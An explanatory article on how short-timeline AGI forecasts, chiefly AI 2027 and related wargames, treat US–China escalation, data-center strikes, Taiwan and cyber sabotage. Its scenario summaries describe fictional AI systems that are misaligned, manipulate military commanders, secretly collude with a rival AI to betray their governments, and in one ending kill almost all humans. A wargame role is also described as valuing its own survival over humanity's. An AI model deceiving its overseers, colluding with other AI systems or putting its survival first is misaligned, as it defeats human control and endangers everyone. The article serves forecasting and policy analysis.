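# Military escalation, data-center sabotage and Taiwan in short-timeline AGI forecasts

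## Scenario forecasts, AI chips and deterrence: the background

In several detailed forecasts, artificial general intelligence (AGI) arrives in the late 2020s during a contest between the United States and China. AGI is AI that can do nearly all the cognitive work that people can do. Anyone who writes such a forecast has to decide whether the losing state would attack, bargain or give in when its rival is months from superintelligence, meaning AI far better than the best humans at nearly every cognitive task.

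The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that forecasts the course of AI, expects the AI race to end in war, a deal or "effective surrender". It reasons that a country far enough ahead in AI will by default gain a decisive military lead as well, so other governments will press for an international agreement to prevent this. If they don't get one, they may go to war rather than submit.

The forecasters think a lead of a few months is large enough to fight over because they expect AI to take over AI research itself. They measure the effect with an AI R&D progress multiplier, which is how many times faster algorithmic research goes with AI help than with humans alone. In the project's main scenario, the multiplier reaches 25 once AI systems surpass human AI researchers. At that rate, three months of work equals 75 months, or a little over six years, of research at the old speed. If research speeds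 up less, or if the laggard can copy the leader's work nearly as fast as the leader produces it, there is a fourth possible outcome, a long rivalry that neither side wins outright.

### Scenarios and probability forecasts

A short-timeline scenario is a dated, detailed story of how AGI might arrive within a few years, written as a forecast or as a plan. The best known, *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, April 2025), follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, and its Chinese rival, DeepCent, through the theft of an American model and an arms race to two alternative endings. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, directs the AI Futures Project; Scott Alexander, a blogger, turned the team's text into a readable story. The team wrote the scenario one period at a time, each following from the last, then scrapped the draft and started again. They drew on about 25 tabletop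 exercises and comments from more than 100 people.

A probability forecast, such as a 50 percent chance of AGI by 2030, covers many possible dates and leaves open how AGI arrives. A scenario describes one path in detail, and each added detail makes the whole story less likely. Ten steps in a row, each 80 percent likely given the ones before, have a joint probability of about 11 percent. Kokotajlo and colleagues accept this limit, calling their story one of many possible futures even though they aimed for predictive accuracy. They defend the exercise by comparing it to the American military's practice of gaming out a war over Taiwan, where working through the details makes planners notice questions they would miss if they had only a probability.

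The date in the scenario's title has caused much confusion. Its authors considered 2027 the modal year for AGI, the single likeliest one. Their medians, the dates by which they gave AGI an even chance, were 2028 for Kokotajlo and 2031 for his co-author Eli Lifland, according to the AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*. The median falls later than the mode when a forecast has a long tail of later dates. If someone gives the years 2027 to 2030 chances of 20, 15, 10 and 8 percent and spreads the rest over later decades, the mode is 2027 but the median is 2030. In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, Alexander asked whether the team really thought things would move this fast and answered "Sort of no".

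Those medians first moved later and have now moved sharply earlier. Kokotajlo's reached 2030 in November 2025, and Lifland's reached 2035 by January 2026. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, November 10, 2026) forecasts that an AI able to replace a company's whole human research staff will probably arrive during 2027, and gives a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. Both forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows AI progress. The biggest reason for the move to earlier dates was METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR, an evaluation group with inside access to the company, estimated that Anthropic now makes AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, and guessed that AI accounts for most of the gain.

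Expert forecasts of AGI range from next year to mid-century. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), which surveyed experts in April and May, the median expert expected AGI in 2050 if it comes this century, with a one-in-four chance by 2039. But Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, found that experts had underestimated progress over the previous 18 months, and that superforecasters, people with strong records in predicting world events, had underestimated it even more. Since METR's report, Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, has put the chance of the automated research staff at somewhat under 50 percent for 2027. Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, objects that extra computing power for experiments may explain much of Anthropic's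 speed-up and that faster AI research need not lead quickly to mastery of everything else.

Scenario forecasts can be checked against events. In August 2026 the AI Futures Project judged that real progress was running at 70 to 90 percent of the scenario's pace. The scenario's political predictions had been less accurate. In it, the Chinese leadership merges the country's AI projects in mid-2026 and strongly backs acquiring compute, the specialised processing power on which AI runs. The forecasters, who say they are not China experts, concluded that this had probably not happened. The discrepancy matters for predictions of war because a government that does not believe it is losing a decisive AI race has little reason to attack anyone over it.

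The results of the team's own tabletop exercise need a similar caveat. The team has run the exercise more than 30 times, with 8 to 14 players over four hours. According to the AI Futures Project's *About Us* page, the players always resort to cyberattacks, sometimes one side invades Taiwan, and a few runs end in a third world war. But every game opens in April 2027 of the story, when China already has a stolen American model and is close behind. The organisers chose that moment because it is the last one that feels to them anywhere near a robust prediction. All the escalation therefore happens after the point where they trust the story, so the results show how informed people behave once they accept the premise but can't be used to estimate how often the premise would lead to war.

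### Why data centers and chips are targets

Developers train a model by adjusting its weights, the numbers that make it up, in a long series of small steps. At each step, thousands of chips process different parts of the data or model, then exchange results before moving on. Slow links between them leave expensive chips idle, so companies prefer to keep the chips together on one campus.

Kokotajlo and colleagues put the training of GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model, at 2 × 10²⁵ operations and that of their fictional Agent-1 at 4 × 10²⁷, two hundred times as many. An H100, the Nvidia chip that analysts use as a yardstick, performs perhaps 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second in a real training run. At that rate, training Agent-1 would take more than 300,000 years on a single H100 and about four months on a million of them.

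Few data centers hold the equivalent of a million H100 chips. Epoch AI, a research group that keeps a public database of large AI data centers, estimates that the largest, Colossus 2 in Memphis, Tennessee, holds the equivalent of 1.475 million. The next four are also in the United States and hold the equivalent of 0.77 to 1.02 million each. Together, the 99 sites in the database can draw 20.4 gigawatts, including cooling, which is nearly twice New York City's peak demand.

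Installations of this size are very hard to hide. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* explains how its staff study them using satellite pictures, building permits and company statements. Chips turn almost all their electricity into heat, so the cooling equipment outside a building shows roughly how much power the chips inside can use. An intelligence service with better cameras and its own spies can presumably learn more. A map of these sites would be as useful to an inspector as to a missile planner. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* recommends satellite pictures as one way to check whether countries are keeping a future AI agreement.

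An attacker who destroyed one campus would delay a leading AI program's biggest training runs, but to stop the program they would have to hit many campuses and perhaps keep hitting them. Epoch AI estimated in September 2026 that the 86 sites it then covered held 44 percent of the world's AI compute, so more than half was elsewhere. Companies can also train across several sites at once, with some loss of efficiency, as Google did with its largest Gemini model in 2023. The record computing capacity at a single site doubles every seven months, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers* page, and the largest sites take under two years to build from empty land.

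China has much less AI computing capacity to attack. Huawei's data center at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, holds the equivalent of about 81,000 H100s, according to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* entry. On the assumptions above, it would need nearly four years for the training run that Colossus 2 could finish in eleven weeks. The AI Futures Project thinks 12 percent is still a reasonable figure for China's share of world AI compute, though it says it doesn't have a great sense of the true number. The shortage starts with manufacturing. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* estimates that even a hundredfold increase in Huawei's AI chip production by 2027 would leave it below half of Nvidia's output. The Council also argues for keeping American export controls, calculating that three million of Nvidia's H200 chips, sold to China in 2026, would exceed what China could make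 for itself until 2028 or 2029 at the earliest.

Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) makes the AI chips that Nvidia, Google and Amazon design. It has opened a factory in Arizona, but most of its advanced production remains in Taiwan, an island that China claims as its own territory. TSMC's factories therefore give a losing state a second kind of target, besides data centers. If a war closed them, chips already installed in Memphis or Texas would keep working, but growth would stop. If the largest site would otherwise double every seven months, a full year without new chips would leave it at less than a third of its expected size. The loss would fall more heavily on the United States than on China, because American companies buy most of these chips and Washington already restricts China's access to the best of them. Whether that gives Beijing a reason to act also depends on the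 military risk.

### Deterrence, escalation and preventive attack

Deterrence means persuading an adversary not to do something by convincing it that it would end up worse off. A state can threaten punishment afterwards, or it can make the attempt look hopeless, which strategists call deterrence by denial. In the simplest model of deterrence by punishment, a government holds back when *p* × *C* is greater than *G*, where *G* is what it hopes to gain, *C* is the harm it would suffer in retaliation and *p* is how likely it thinks retaliation is. With nuclear weapons, *C* is so large that even a doubtful threat can work. Superintelligence raises *G*, because a government that expects permanent dominance from winning the race, or permanent subjection from losing it, may accept dangers it would refuse over anything else. The threat must also be conditional, because a state that expects to be attacked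 either way has no reason to hold back.

Nuclear deterrence rests on second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after absorbing a first strike. Governments secure it mainly by hiding some of their weapons, on submarines at sea or on mobile launchers, so that no enemy can expect to destroy them all at once. Where both sides have it, neither gains by striking first. A technology that could find the submarines or stop the missiles would remove that ability to retaliate, which is one reason a nuclear power might fear a rival's superintelligence before anyone had used it as a weapon.

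A preventive attack aims to stop a rival from becoming stronger later. It differs from a pre-emptive attack, which a state launches because it believes the enemy is about to strike. A state that expects to lose ground may consider prevention because it compares a war now with a worse position in a few years. The political scientist James Fearon argued that such a state may choose to fight, even though both sides would prefer a settlement, because it cannot rely on the rising state's promises. The rising state may sincerely offer not to abuse its future strength, but nobody can hold it to the offer once it has that strength.

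Few governments go straight from peace to all-out war. Strategists describe escalation as a ladder of increasingly severe hostile steps, from spying through sabotage and limited strikes to nuclear exchange. The opposing sides do not always agree on how severe a step is. One side may regard an attack on a data center as a limited strike on a company's property, while the other treats it as an attack on the homeland.

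The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 involved all of this. American aircraft photographed Soviet nuclear missile sites under construction in Cuba, and several of President John Kennedy's advisers wanted to launch a preventive attack, bombing the sites before the missiles were ready. But the air force could not promise to destroy every missile, and the raids would have killed Soviet soldiers and invited retaliation, perhaps against West Berlin. Kennedy chose a less escalatory step, a naval "quarantine" that turned back further arms shipments and gave the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, time to reconsider. Khrushchev withdrew the missiles in return for a public promise not to invade Cuba and a secret one to remove American missiles from Turkey. The two leaders reached this bargain even though they did not have events under control. On October 27 a Soviet crew in Cuba shot down an American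 spy plane without Moscow's approval. The same day, American ships dropped practice depth charges around a Soviet submarine without knowing that it carried a nuclear torpedo.

Kennedy had photographs of the Cuban launch sites, which revealed a good deal about the missiles. A satellite picture of a data center shows its power supply but very little about the model being trained there. Even with close access, researchers at METR and Anthropic remained unsure how to interpret what they had seen, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. A foreign government deciding whether to strike would normally know less than they did. It could attack a program that was years from any decisive result, or hold off because its last reliable report was six months old.

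## AI 2027: from stolen model weights to plans for bombing data centers

In *AI 2027*, the contest between the American and Chinese governments turns openly hostile when China steals the weights of an American AI model. By mid-2026, DeepCent is about six months behind OpenBrain, and some Chinese officials are already asking whether to blockade or invade Taiwan to end the West's advantage in chips. The intelligence agencies have a less drastic option, stealing OpenBrain's model weights. They may get only one chance, because OpenBrain will notice and tighten its security, so the leadership has to choose between taking Agent-1 now and waiting for a better model, and it decides to wait. Agent-1 at first speeds up OpenBrain's algorithmic research by half, whereas Agent-2, which arrives in January 2027, triples it.

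### The theft of Agent-2 and the failed reprisal

AI 2027 sets the theft in February 2027. An insider with administrator access, who may be willing, coerced or unaware, gives the thieves a way into about 25 servers that run Agent-2. They extract the encryption keys and copy roughly 4 percent of the 3-terabyte model from each server. Each piece is around 100 gigabytes and takes a couple of minutes to transfer. The thieves keep each server below 1 gigabyte a second to avoid an obvious spike in traffic, and finish in under two hours. A copy of Agent-1 that monitors the network notices an odd transfer, but the weights reach China anyway.

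The American president retaliates by authorising cyberattacks to sabotage DeepCent. By then China has moved 40 percent of its AI compute to a guarded campus beside the Tianwan nuclear power plant. Engineers there have disconnected the machines from all outside networks and isolated parts of the project from one another. The American attacks do no serious immediate damage. Both governments then move military forces around Taiwan to show their resolve, while DeepCent works to get its stolen model running efficiently.

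The forecasters still consider such a theft plausible. They kept it in AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), a follow-up in which two other American companies trail OpenBrain by only a month.

After the theft, OpenBrain closes most of the fast connections out of its data centers, so a second theft of the same kind would take more than three months. Each side has now blocked the other's easiest form of attack, which largely explains why both governments later consider force. By October, advisers to the American project assume that sabotaging DeepCent would probably require kinetic strikes, because hacking has failed. The campus that protects China's chips from hackers also makes them easier to bomb, because by August it holds 60 percent of the country's AI compute in one place.

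### August 2027: both governments consider force

By late summer, AI systems do most of OpenBrain's research. American defense officials are studying possibilities they would have dismissed a year earlier, including that AI could undermine nuclear deterrence and that a six-month lead in hacking could leave an opponent "blind and defenseless".

| August 2027 in the story | Share of world AI compute | AI R&D progress multiplier |
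|---|---|---|
| DeepCent | 10% | 10 |
| OpenBrain | 20% | 25 |
| All American companies, including OpenBrain | 70% | not given |

If the two companies' human researchers would work equally fast without AI, DeepCent needs two and a half months to do what OpenBrain does in one. Yet DeepCent is two months behind in both August and October. These figures don't obviously conflict, because OpenBrain's own multiplier was 10 in June, so DeepCent is following roughly the same accelerating path two months later. The delay stays at two months while the amount of research it represents keeps growing. OpenBrain's multiplier reaches about 50 in September, and two months at that speed equal 100 months, or more than eight years, of unaided research. A Chinese leader who looked only at the calendar would badly underestimate how far behind DeepCent is.

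The American government draws up plans in case something threatens its lead. The milder plan relies on the Defense Production Act, a law that lets the president direct private industry for national defense. Officials could use it to take data centers from other American AI companies and give them to OpenBrain, raising its share of world compute from 20 to 50 percent. The White House also asks the Pentagon to plan kinetic attacks on Chinese data centers as a last resort, so both countries are preparing preventive attacks.

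Chinese leaders discuss their own options more urgently. The doves want to try again to steal the weights, perhaps by sending people into a data center. The hawks want action against Taiwan, because TSMC still makes more than 80 percent of American AI chips. China also has an interest in an arms-control treaty and sounds out American diplomats, but without success, because officials in Washington prefer to widen their lead.

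China's weak bargaining position helps explain this refusal. In a later game that the AI Futures Project ran, the Chinese leadership was unusually competent and considered both American dominance and human extinction unacceptable, but it still failed to get a treaty. China was behind in compute and had nothing to offer an American government determined to keep its lead. A weaker state can offer not to attack, but that offer has little value unless the stronger state believes an attack might come.

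### The race ending

In September OpenBrain's researchers find signs that their newest model, Agent-4, is misaligned, meaning it pursues goals other than those its developers tried to give it. A joint committee of company leaders and government officials must decide whether to keep using it. Those who want to continue point out that a pause would sacrifice the American lead unless the government either sabotaged the Chinese project or negotiated a last-minute treaty, both of which look extreme and unlikely. The story splits at the committee's vote, which is 6–4 to continue in one ending and 6–4 to slow down in the other.

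If the committee continues, DeepCent is three months behind by November. China's General Secretary understands that the United States may soon be able to bring down his government. Evidence from Chinese safety researchers that advanced AI may be misaligned has also frightened him. He offers unprecedented concessions for a treaty to pause development. OpenBrain's leaders ask the president why he should stop while he is winning, and he continues development.

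China doesn't attack. During 2028 Agent-5, the successor to Agent-4, convinces American commanders that China is building terrifying new weapons, and DeepCent's AI makes the same case about the United States in Beijing. Both countries set up special economic zones, where AI systems direct new factories with few legal restrictions. By the end of the year the zones are producing a million robots a month. Most of the new capacity goes into building more factories, and some into weapons.

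Kokotajlo and colleagues list several weapons that Agent-5 might propose. Underwater drones could follow an enemy's nuclear submarines and attack them all at once, removing the enemy's second-strike capability. Spies could smuggle in swarms of small drones and launch them at data centers from a few kilometers away. By 2029 each country also has better nuclear missiles and missile defenses. But the two states never use any of these weapons in a war against each other. Neither the Pentagon's plan for bombing Chinese data centers nor Taiwan comes up again in this ending.

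In 2029 the two AI systems propose a settlement. Both countries would stop their military build-up and replace their AI with Consensus-1, a jointly designed successor that is supposed to want both nations to flourish. In reality the two misaligned systems have compromised between their own goals because they would rather not fight each other. The human leaders believe they have avoided a war. In mid-2030 Consensus-1 kills almost everyone with biological weapons.

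### The slowdown ending

If the committee votes to slow down, OpenBrain eventually shuts off Agent-4 and trains a safer but weaker model. The president uses the Defense Production Act much as officials had planned in August, and OpenBrain's share of world compute rises to 50 percent. But OpenBrain loses its lead because of the retraining. By December 2027 the two companies have AI of similar ability, and their security is tight enough that neither side can win through hacking.

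China nonetheless expects to lose, because OpenBrain now has five times as much compute. AI does all the research in both countries, so brilliant human researchers can no longer make up for a shortage of chips. The Chinese leaders want both sides to slow down and are considering war if that fails. They were preparing to invade Taiwan anyway. Diplomats discuss a pause, a shared international project and an inspection agency like the one for nuclear energy, but agree on none of them. Neither government wants to look as if it is giving in, and neither trusts the available ways to detect cheating.

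By February 2028 OpenBrain has regained a small lead, with a multiplier of 200 against DeepCent's 150. Its new model, Safer-3, tells the president that the United States could hold back and let China overtake it, make a compromise, or race for an advantage so large that it could defeat China militarily or destroy its government from within. Safer-3 warns that China might see what was happening and start a war, possibly a nuclear one. Beijing is already making vague threats. The president chooses to race. He reasons that China may not fight, and that if it does, the two sides can probably make a deal before anyone uses nuclear weapons.

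Both countries build robot factories, and the Pentagon gets first claim on American robots. A summit in June 2028 fails after American diplomats tell the Chinese that China's AI, DeepCent-2, is probably misaligned. The Chinese suspect a trick and refuse to hand over DeepCent-2's weights for inspection.

The diplomats are right. In July DeepCent-2 secretly offers to betray China for a share of the resources in space, and OpenBrain's superintelligence, Safer-4, accepts. The two systems also write a generous public treaty to hide the bargain, and both governments sign it. Safer-4 tells the White House about the secret deal, but Chinese leaders know only the public version. Two years later, pro-democracy protests break out in China, and the government's AI sabotages efforts to suppress them. A bloodless coup, aided by drones, leads to elections. Countries then join a world government that is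 called the United Nations but is plainly under American control.

### Why neither ending contains a war

AI Futures Project's *Summary* of the scenario gives three outcomes for the race: war, a deal or effective surrender, in which the other states accept that the leader can dictate to them. Neither ending fits these neatly. The 2028 treaty is formally a deal, but China's government falls two years later and the United States dominates what follows, which is close to surrender, except that the Chinese leaders didn't know they were surrendering. In the race ending, both human governments sign a deal and lose everything to their AI systems. Each ending also has a long interval, more than a year in the race version, when China has failed to get a treaty and neither fights nor gives in.

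The story never shows the meeting at which Chinese leaders decide against war, so their reason has to be inferred from their circumstances. Most likely, they still hope to deter an attack or catch up. In the race ending, DeepCent is only three months behind and has a mildly superhuman AI of its own in early 2028, along with factories for advanced weapons. This is a sensible motive for restraint, but it is hard to reconcile with the claim that a lead of a few months is decisive. If the Chinese leaders believed that claim, November 2027 would be their last good chance to attack.

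The settlement depends on technology that does not exist when the two governments first negotiate. Fearon's problem, described earlier, is that a state growing stronger can't bind itself to behave well later. AI 2027 solves it by having both countries gradually replace their chips with new ones that can run only an AI built to enforce the treaty. A government that broke the agreement when the replacement was 30 percent complete would have to fight that 30 percent of its own infrastructure as well as all of its rival's. However, each government has to trust the AI that designs this mechanism, and in both endings at least one of them is wrong to do so.

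The scenario avoids war mainly because the misaligned AI systems prefer bargaining to fighting, with human deterrence playing a small part. A reader who accepts everything up to late 2027 but expects the AI systems to obey their governments would need a different ending, and a Chinese attack would be a serious possibility.

Neither ending of AI 2027 includes a war, but that is weak evidence that the team thinks war is unlikely. They based the race ending on what seemed most plausible to them at each step, and a story written this way will usually leave out an event that has, say, a 25 percent chance, however terrible it would be. They then wrote the slowdown ending to find the most likely route to an outcome where humans stay in control, and a world war would have got in the way.

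Scott Alexander takes the danger of war more seriously than a reader of the two endings might expect. His *My Takeaways From AI 2027* (2025), which gives his own opinions and not the team's, compares superintelligence to a monopoly on nuclear weapons. He argues that a state that expects its rival to get such a weapon next year must either surrender or try "some desperate gambit" to stop it. He suggests China might consider kinetic strikes on American data centers, though he also thinks the danger could lead to a deal if everyone saw it coming.

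The Soviet Union lived through an American nuclear monopoly from 1945 to 1949 and did neither, which weakens the analogy. It kept a large army in Europe and built its own bomb. The United States did not use its monopoly to attack, although the mathematician John von Neumann wanted it to. Alexander answers that superintelligence might allow a bloodless change of regime, so a government that would never launch a nuclear first strike might still use superintelligence. If he is right, and if an AI could do this to a nuclear power, the leader has fewer reasons to hold back than the United States had in the 1940s, and the laggard has more to fear.

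Some critics think the team made China too passive. *AI 2027 versus World War 2027*, a critique posted online, argues that China could already occupy Taiwan, though with heavy losses, and would certainly do so if its government's legitimacy were at stake. One reader who agreed added that the loss of Taiwan's chips could leave the two countries with about equal compute, so neither would have a lead it could give up to work on safety. The slowdown ending would then no longer work, because it depends on OpenBrain having so much more compute in reserve that it can risk falling back.

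### The tabletop exercise

Players in the team's tabletop exercise fight more readily than the characters in AI 2027, and a few games have ended in world war. Most games continue until somebody builds superintelligence. In some games, according to the AI Futures Project, governments hardly react and the leading company ends up with the power.

In *A crisis simulation changed how I think about AI risk*, the former OpenAI researcher Steven Adler describes a game he took part in. About a dozen people sat around a conference table, each with a role such as the American president or the president's chief of staff. One man represented everyone working on AI safety, and Adler played the AI. Each 30-minute round represented a few months, and a facilitator from the team guided the players. Dice determined the AI's values at the start, and Adler's roll gave him a system that was not evil but would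 put its own survival ahead of humanity's good.

The players choose what their governments and companies do, but AI abilities grow at the speed given in *AI 2027*. Everyone in the game therefore knows that superintelligence is coming and roughly when, which removes one of the best reasons for waiting. Real leaders would not know this. They would be arguing over incomplete intelligence, and some of their advisers would expect progress to stall. The game also allows only half an hour for months of diplomacy, and nobody has to persuade a reluctant general or a legislature.

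The scenario and the exercises are not independent evidence. The team used early exercises to write the scenario, and the current exercise starts from a point inside it. If AI 2027 is wrong about Chinese theft, for example, or about how close DeepCent would be, the exercises would repeat the mistake.

Past participants include researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, congressional staff and journalists. The project's description of them does not mention Chinese officials or military commanders, so most of the moves that "China" makes are probably Westerners' guesses about what Beijing would do.

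The team's description of the exercise does not include a count of how often each outcome occurred. Even a full count would leave wide uncertainty. If three of 30 games ended in world war, and each game were an independent sample of the future, the 95 percent confidence interval for the probability of world war would run from about 2 percent to 27 percent. The real uncertainty is larger, because the games share a starting point, rules and many assumptions.

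The exercise can expose moves and consequences that a writer working alone might miss. In the later game with a more competent China, players destroyed much of the world's compute with non-nuclear missiles. Taiwan immediately became more important, because a month of its chip production was now larger relative to the world's remaining compute. Bombing data centers could therefore increase the incentive to fight over chip factories, a link that appears in neither of the scenario's endings.

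### Results from other games

A separate group of researchers developed *Intelligence Rising*, a role-playing game about possible AI futures, and it has produced a similar pattern. Facilitators ran 43 games over four years. A full game takes four to five hours and typically has four teams, which represent governments such as those of the United States and China and companies such as OpenAI and DeepSeek. Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025) reports that teams that think they are falling behind sometimes use military force to stop the leader from deploying radically transformative AI. The game's developers said this concern had grown over time.

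This is better evidence than another run of the *AI 2027* exercise would be, because *Intelligence Rising* has different designers and rules and does not start with the theft of Agent-2. It suggests that attacks by the losing side don't depend on one team's scenario. But "sometimes" again gives no usable probability, and its players also have to imagine that AI will become powerful enough to transform the world. Neither game can show how many officials in Beijing or Washington will accept that idea, or how soon.

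Great-power conflict can dominate the *AI 2027* exercise even when the organisers want to study something else. *AGI × Animals Wargame* describes how animal welfare campaigners ran the exercise once as written, then adapted it to study their own movement's prospects, bringing 19 of the movement's leaders together in Warsaw in September 2025. According to the organisers' summary, moves by the great powers and shocks to the food supply repeatedly overrode the players' efforts for animals, and governments worried more about unrest and the risk of war than about animals. The campaigners had written a new starting scenario but kept much of the original format, so it is hard to tell whether great-power conflict would really crowd out other concerns or whether this kind of game rewards players who start conflicts.

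The outcome of a war game can depend heavily on who is playing. The National Security Institute (NSI) at George Mason University ran the same Taiwan crisis with two versions of the American National Security Council, one led by humans and one by AI. In NSI's *Artificial Instinct AI vs. Human Decisionmaking in a Simulated Taiwan Strait Conflict* (2024), the human council decided not to defend the small islands of Kinmen and Matsu by force, but it sent escorts to take ships through the Chinese blockade and told China that it considered an attack on an American satellite an act of war. The China team backed down. The AI council acted more cautiously, and China invaded Taiwan.

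NSI attributes the difference to the human council's aggressive moves early in the crisis. That may be right, but the comparison rests on one game of each kind, and a different set of Chinese players could have reversed the result. Different players could also reverse the result of any single AGI exercise, whether it ends in peace or in a third world war.

Some organisers have begun to recruit people closer to power. In July 2026 the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, ran an exercise on AI-enabled cyber threats with members of the House committees on homeland security and on competition with the Chinese Communist Party. CSIS's *Red Kraken* says the purpose was to understand how to strengthen American cyber defenses. Members of Congress can bring knowledge of budgets and politics to such a game, though a president would decide whether to bomb a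 data center.

Varying the game's starting conditions would help estimate the risk of war more than recruiting important players would. Organisers could run the same game with a two-month lead and with a two-year lead, or let some teams wrongly believe that superintelligence was near, and publish how often each group attacked. The reader who replied to *AI 2027 versus World War 2027* asked Kokotajlo's team to release the exercise's rules, which would allow other groups to try this. Kokotajlo now argues for avoiding the race altogether. In 2026 he supported a plan for the United States and China to pause frontier research together, telling Semafor that people who want the benefits of AI need to avoid the risks.

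## How much cyber sabotage could slow a rival: AI 2027's forecast and the record since

The first American cyberattacks on DeepCent in *AI 2027* do little harm. Romeo Dean, who co-wrote the scenario, worked out the numbers for this part of the story in a supplement, *Security Forecast* (2025). Dean estimated how well each company would protect its models, how good its AI would be at hacking, and how much each country could slow the other's research through cyberattacks. Dean expected sabotage to achieve little before late 2027, and then to help mainly the country already ahead.

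### Security levels and the hacking horizon

RAND, an American research organisation, sorts attackers into five grades. A company reaches a security level when it can reliably stop attackers of the corresponding grade.

| Level | Attackers the company can stop | Their budget | Time they can spend |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | Up to $1,000 | Several days |
| 2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets | Up to $10,000 | Several weeks |
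| 3 | Leading criminal groups, industrial spies, disgruntled employees | Up to $1 million | Several months |
| 4 | Intelligence agencies and state-backed groups on ordinary operations | Up to $10 million | About a year |
| 5 | The most capable states on top-priority operations | Up to $1 billion | Several years |

Dean defines the security levels more exactly for model weights. To count as secure at a given level, a company must have a 95 percent chance of stopping attackers who try to copy its best model within two months. Dean put OpenBrain at level 2 in December 2025, level 3 (enough to stop criminals) in December 2026 and level 5 (enough to stop a superpower) in December 2027.

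At a workshop in Berkeley in November 2024, Dean asked 27 security specialists whether a government that made AI security its top defense priority and spent more than $100 billion on it could bring a whole frontier AI project to level 5 in under six months. Six thought it could, and 15 disagreed. Dean allowed about twelve months, partly because the scenario has AI doing much of the security work.

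These levels measure protection against theft, which requires getting terabytes of data out of the building. Sabotage only requires getting something small in and keeping it hidden, so Dean estimated it separately, based on the hacking ability of each side's AI.

The hacking horizon measures that ability. An AI has a horizon of five hours if it can solve half of the hacking tasks that would take a top five-person professional team five hours. Dean started from Cybench, a set of 40 problems from professional hacking contests, the hardest of which took the fastest human team about 25 hours. Contest problems are easier than real attacks because the organisers know each one has a solution. Dean assumed a real team would typically try about five approaches before one worked, so a perfect score on 25-hour contest problems would mean a horizon of five hours.

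Beyond that point Cybench has no harder problems, so Dean extended the curve by assuming that hacking ability would rise with the AI R&D progress multiplier. The figures for the race ending of *AI 2027* follow.

| | December 2026 | April 2027 | August 2027 | December 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenBrain's hacking horizon | 5 hours | 24 hours | 400 hours | 200,000 hours |
| DeepCent's hacking horizon | 2 hours | 10 hours | 100 hours | 4,000 hours |
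| OpenBrain's R&D multiplier | 2 | 5 | 25 | 1,000 |
| DeepCent's R&D multiplier | 1.5 | 4 | 10 | 200 |
| Slowdown the US inflicts on China | 2% | 3% | 10% | 40% |
| Slowdown China inflicts on the US | 1% | 2% | 3% | 5% |

The figures in the last column are far beyond what a test could confirm. Two hundred thousand hours is about a century of full-time work for the five-person team.

### What a 40 percent slowdown is worth

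Dean defines the slowdown as the share of a rival's multiplier that sabotage prevents. If a company's multiplier would have been *M* and sabotage slows it by a share *s*, its actual multiplier is *M* × (1 − *s*). DeepCent's multiplier of 200 in December 2027 reflects a 40 percent cut, so without American sabotage it would have been 200 ÷ 0.6, or about 333. OpenBrain's multiplier of 1,000 reflects a 5 percent cut, so without sabotage it would have been 1,000 ÷ 0.95, or about 1,053.

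Even without sabotage, OpenBrain would be doing research 3.2 times as fast as DeepCent. Sabotage raises that to five times.

Dean's worked example doesn't match the table. Dean writes in a footnote that China held OpenBrain's multiplier down to 25 in August 2027, when it would otherwise have been 27.78. That is a 10 percent cut, but in the table China slows the United States by only 3 percent that month, which would put the undisturbed multiplier at 25.8. Ten percent is the figure for American sabotage of China, so Dean probably took it from the wrong row. The example still shows that the percentage applies to the whole multiplier rather than only to its latest increase, which the definition leaves unclear.

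Percentage losses like these cause only short delays because the multipliers are growing so fast. DeepCent's rises from 10 to 200 in four months, doubling about every four weeks. At that pace it would climb from 200 to 333 in another three weeks. OpenBrain's multiplier doubles even faster and would make up its 5 percent loss in under two days. Damage from earlier months would lengthen both delays somewhat, but they remain short compared with a lead of two or three months.

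This matters for escalation because the country that is behind has the strongest reason to sabotage its rival but, in Dean's forecast, the least ability to do so, since its hackers depend on weaker AI. A Chinese leader who believed these figures would not expect hacking to keep China from losing the race, which would leave diplomacy, physical force or accepting defeat. An American leader could use hacking to extend a lead, but not to stop DeepCent from reaching superintelligence.

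### A poll of about ten people

The estimates rest on an online session that Dean held with ten security specialists in January 2025, with about nine answering each question. Dean asked them to imagine the United States and China sabotaging each other's AI projects, with China's AI able to solve hacking problems that take a top team one day. Their combined answer was that American AI would have to solve problems that take 23.2 times as long for the United States to gain at least an extra month of lead within three months. Dean reads the poll as showing that a side needs an advantage of roughly 10 to 50 times to slow its rival by a third.

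In December 2027, OpenBrain's horizon is 50 times DeepCent's, at the top of that range, and the forecast slowdown is 40 percent. In August, OpenBrain's horizon is only four times DeepCent's, and the forecast slowdown is 10 percent.

Nine answers are weak evidence for any estimate, and the respondents had no past case of one state sabotaging another's AI research to draw on. They were also judging a contest between much weaker systems. Dean took their ratio for a rival with a one-day horizon and applied it to a rival with a 4,000-hour horizon, whose AI would be constantly looking for intruders and repairing flaws. A 50-fold advantage may not mean the same thing in both cases.

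Treating a one-month delay over three months as a one-third slowdown works only if research moves at a steady speed. If a company's multiplier doubles every four weeks, falling a month behind leaves it with less than half the multiplier it would have had. Taken literally, the answer would justify a larger figure than Dean's 40 percent.

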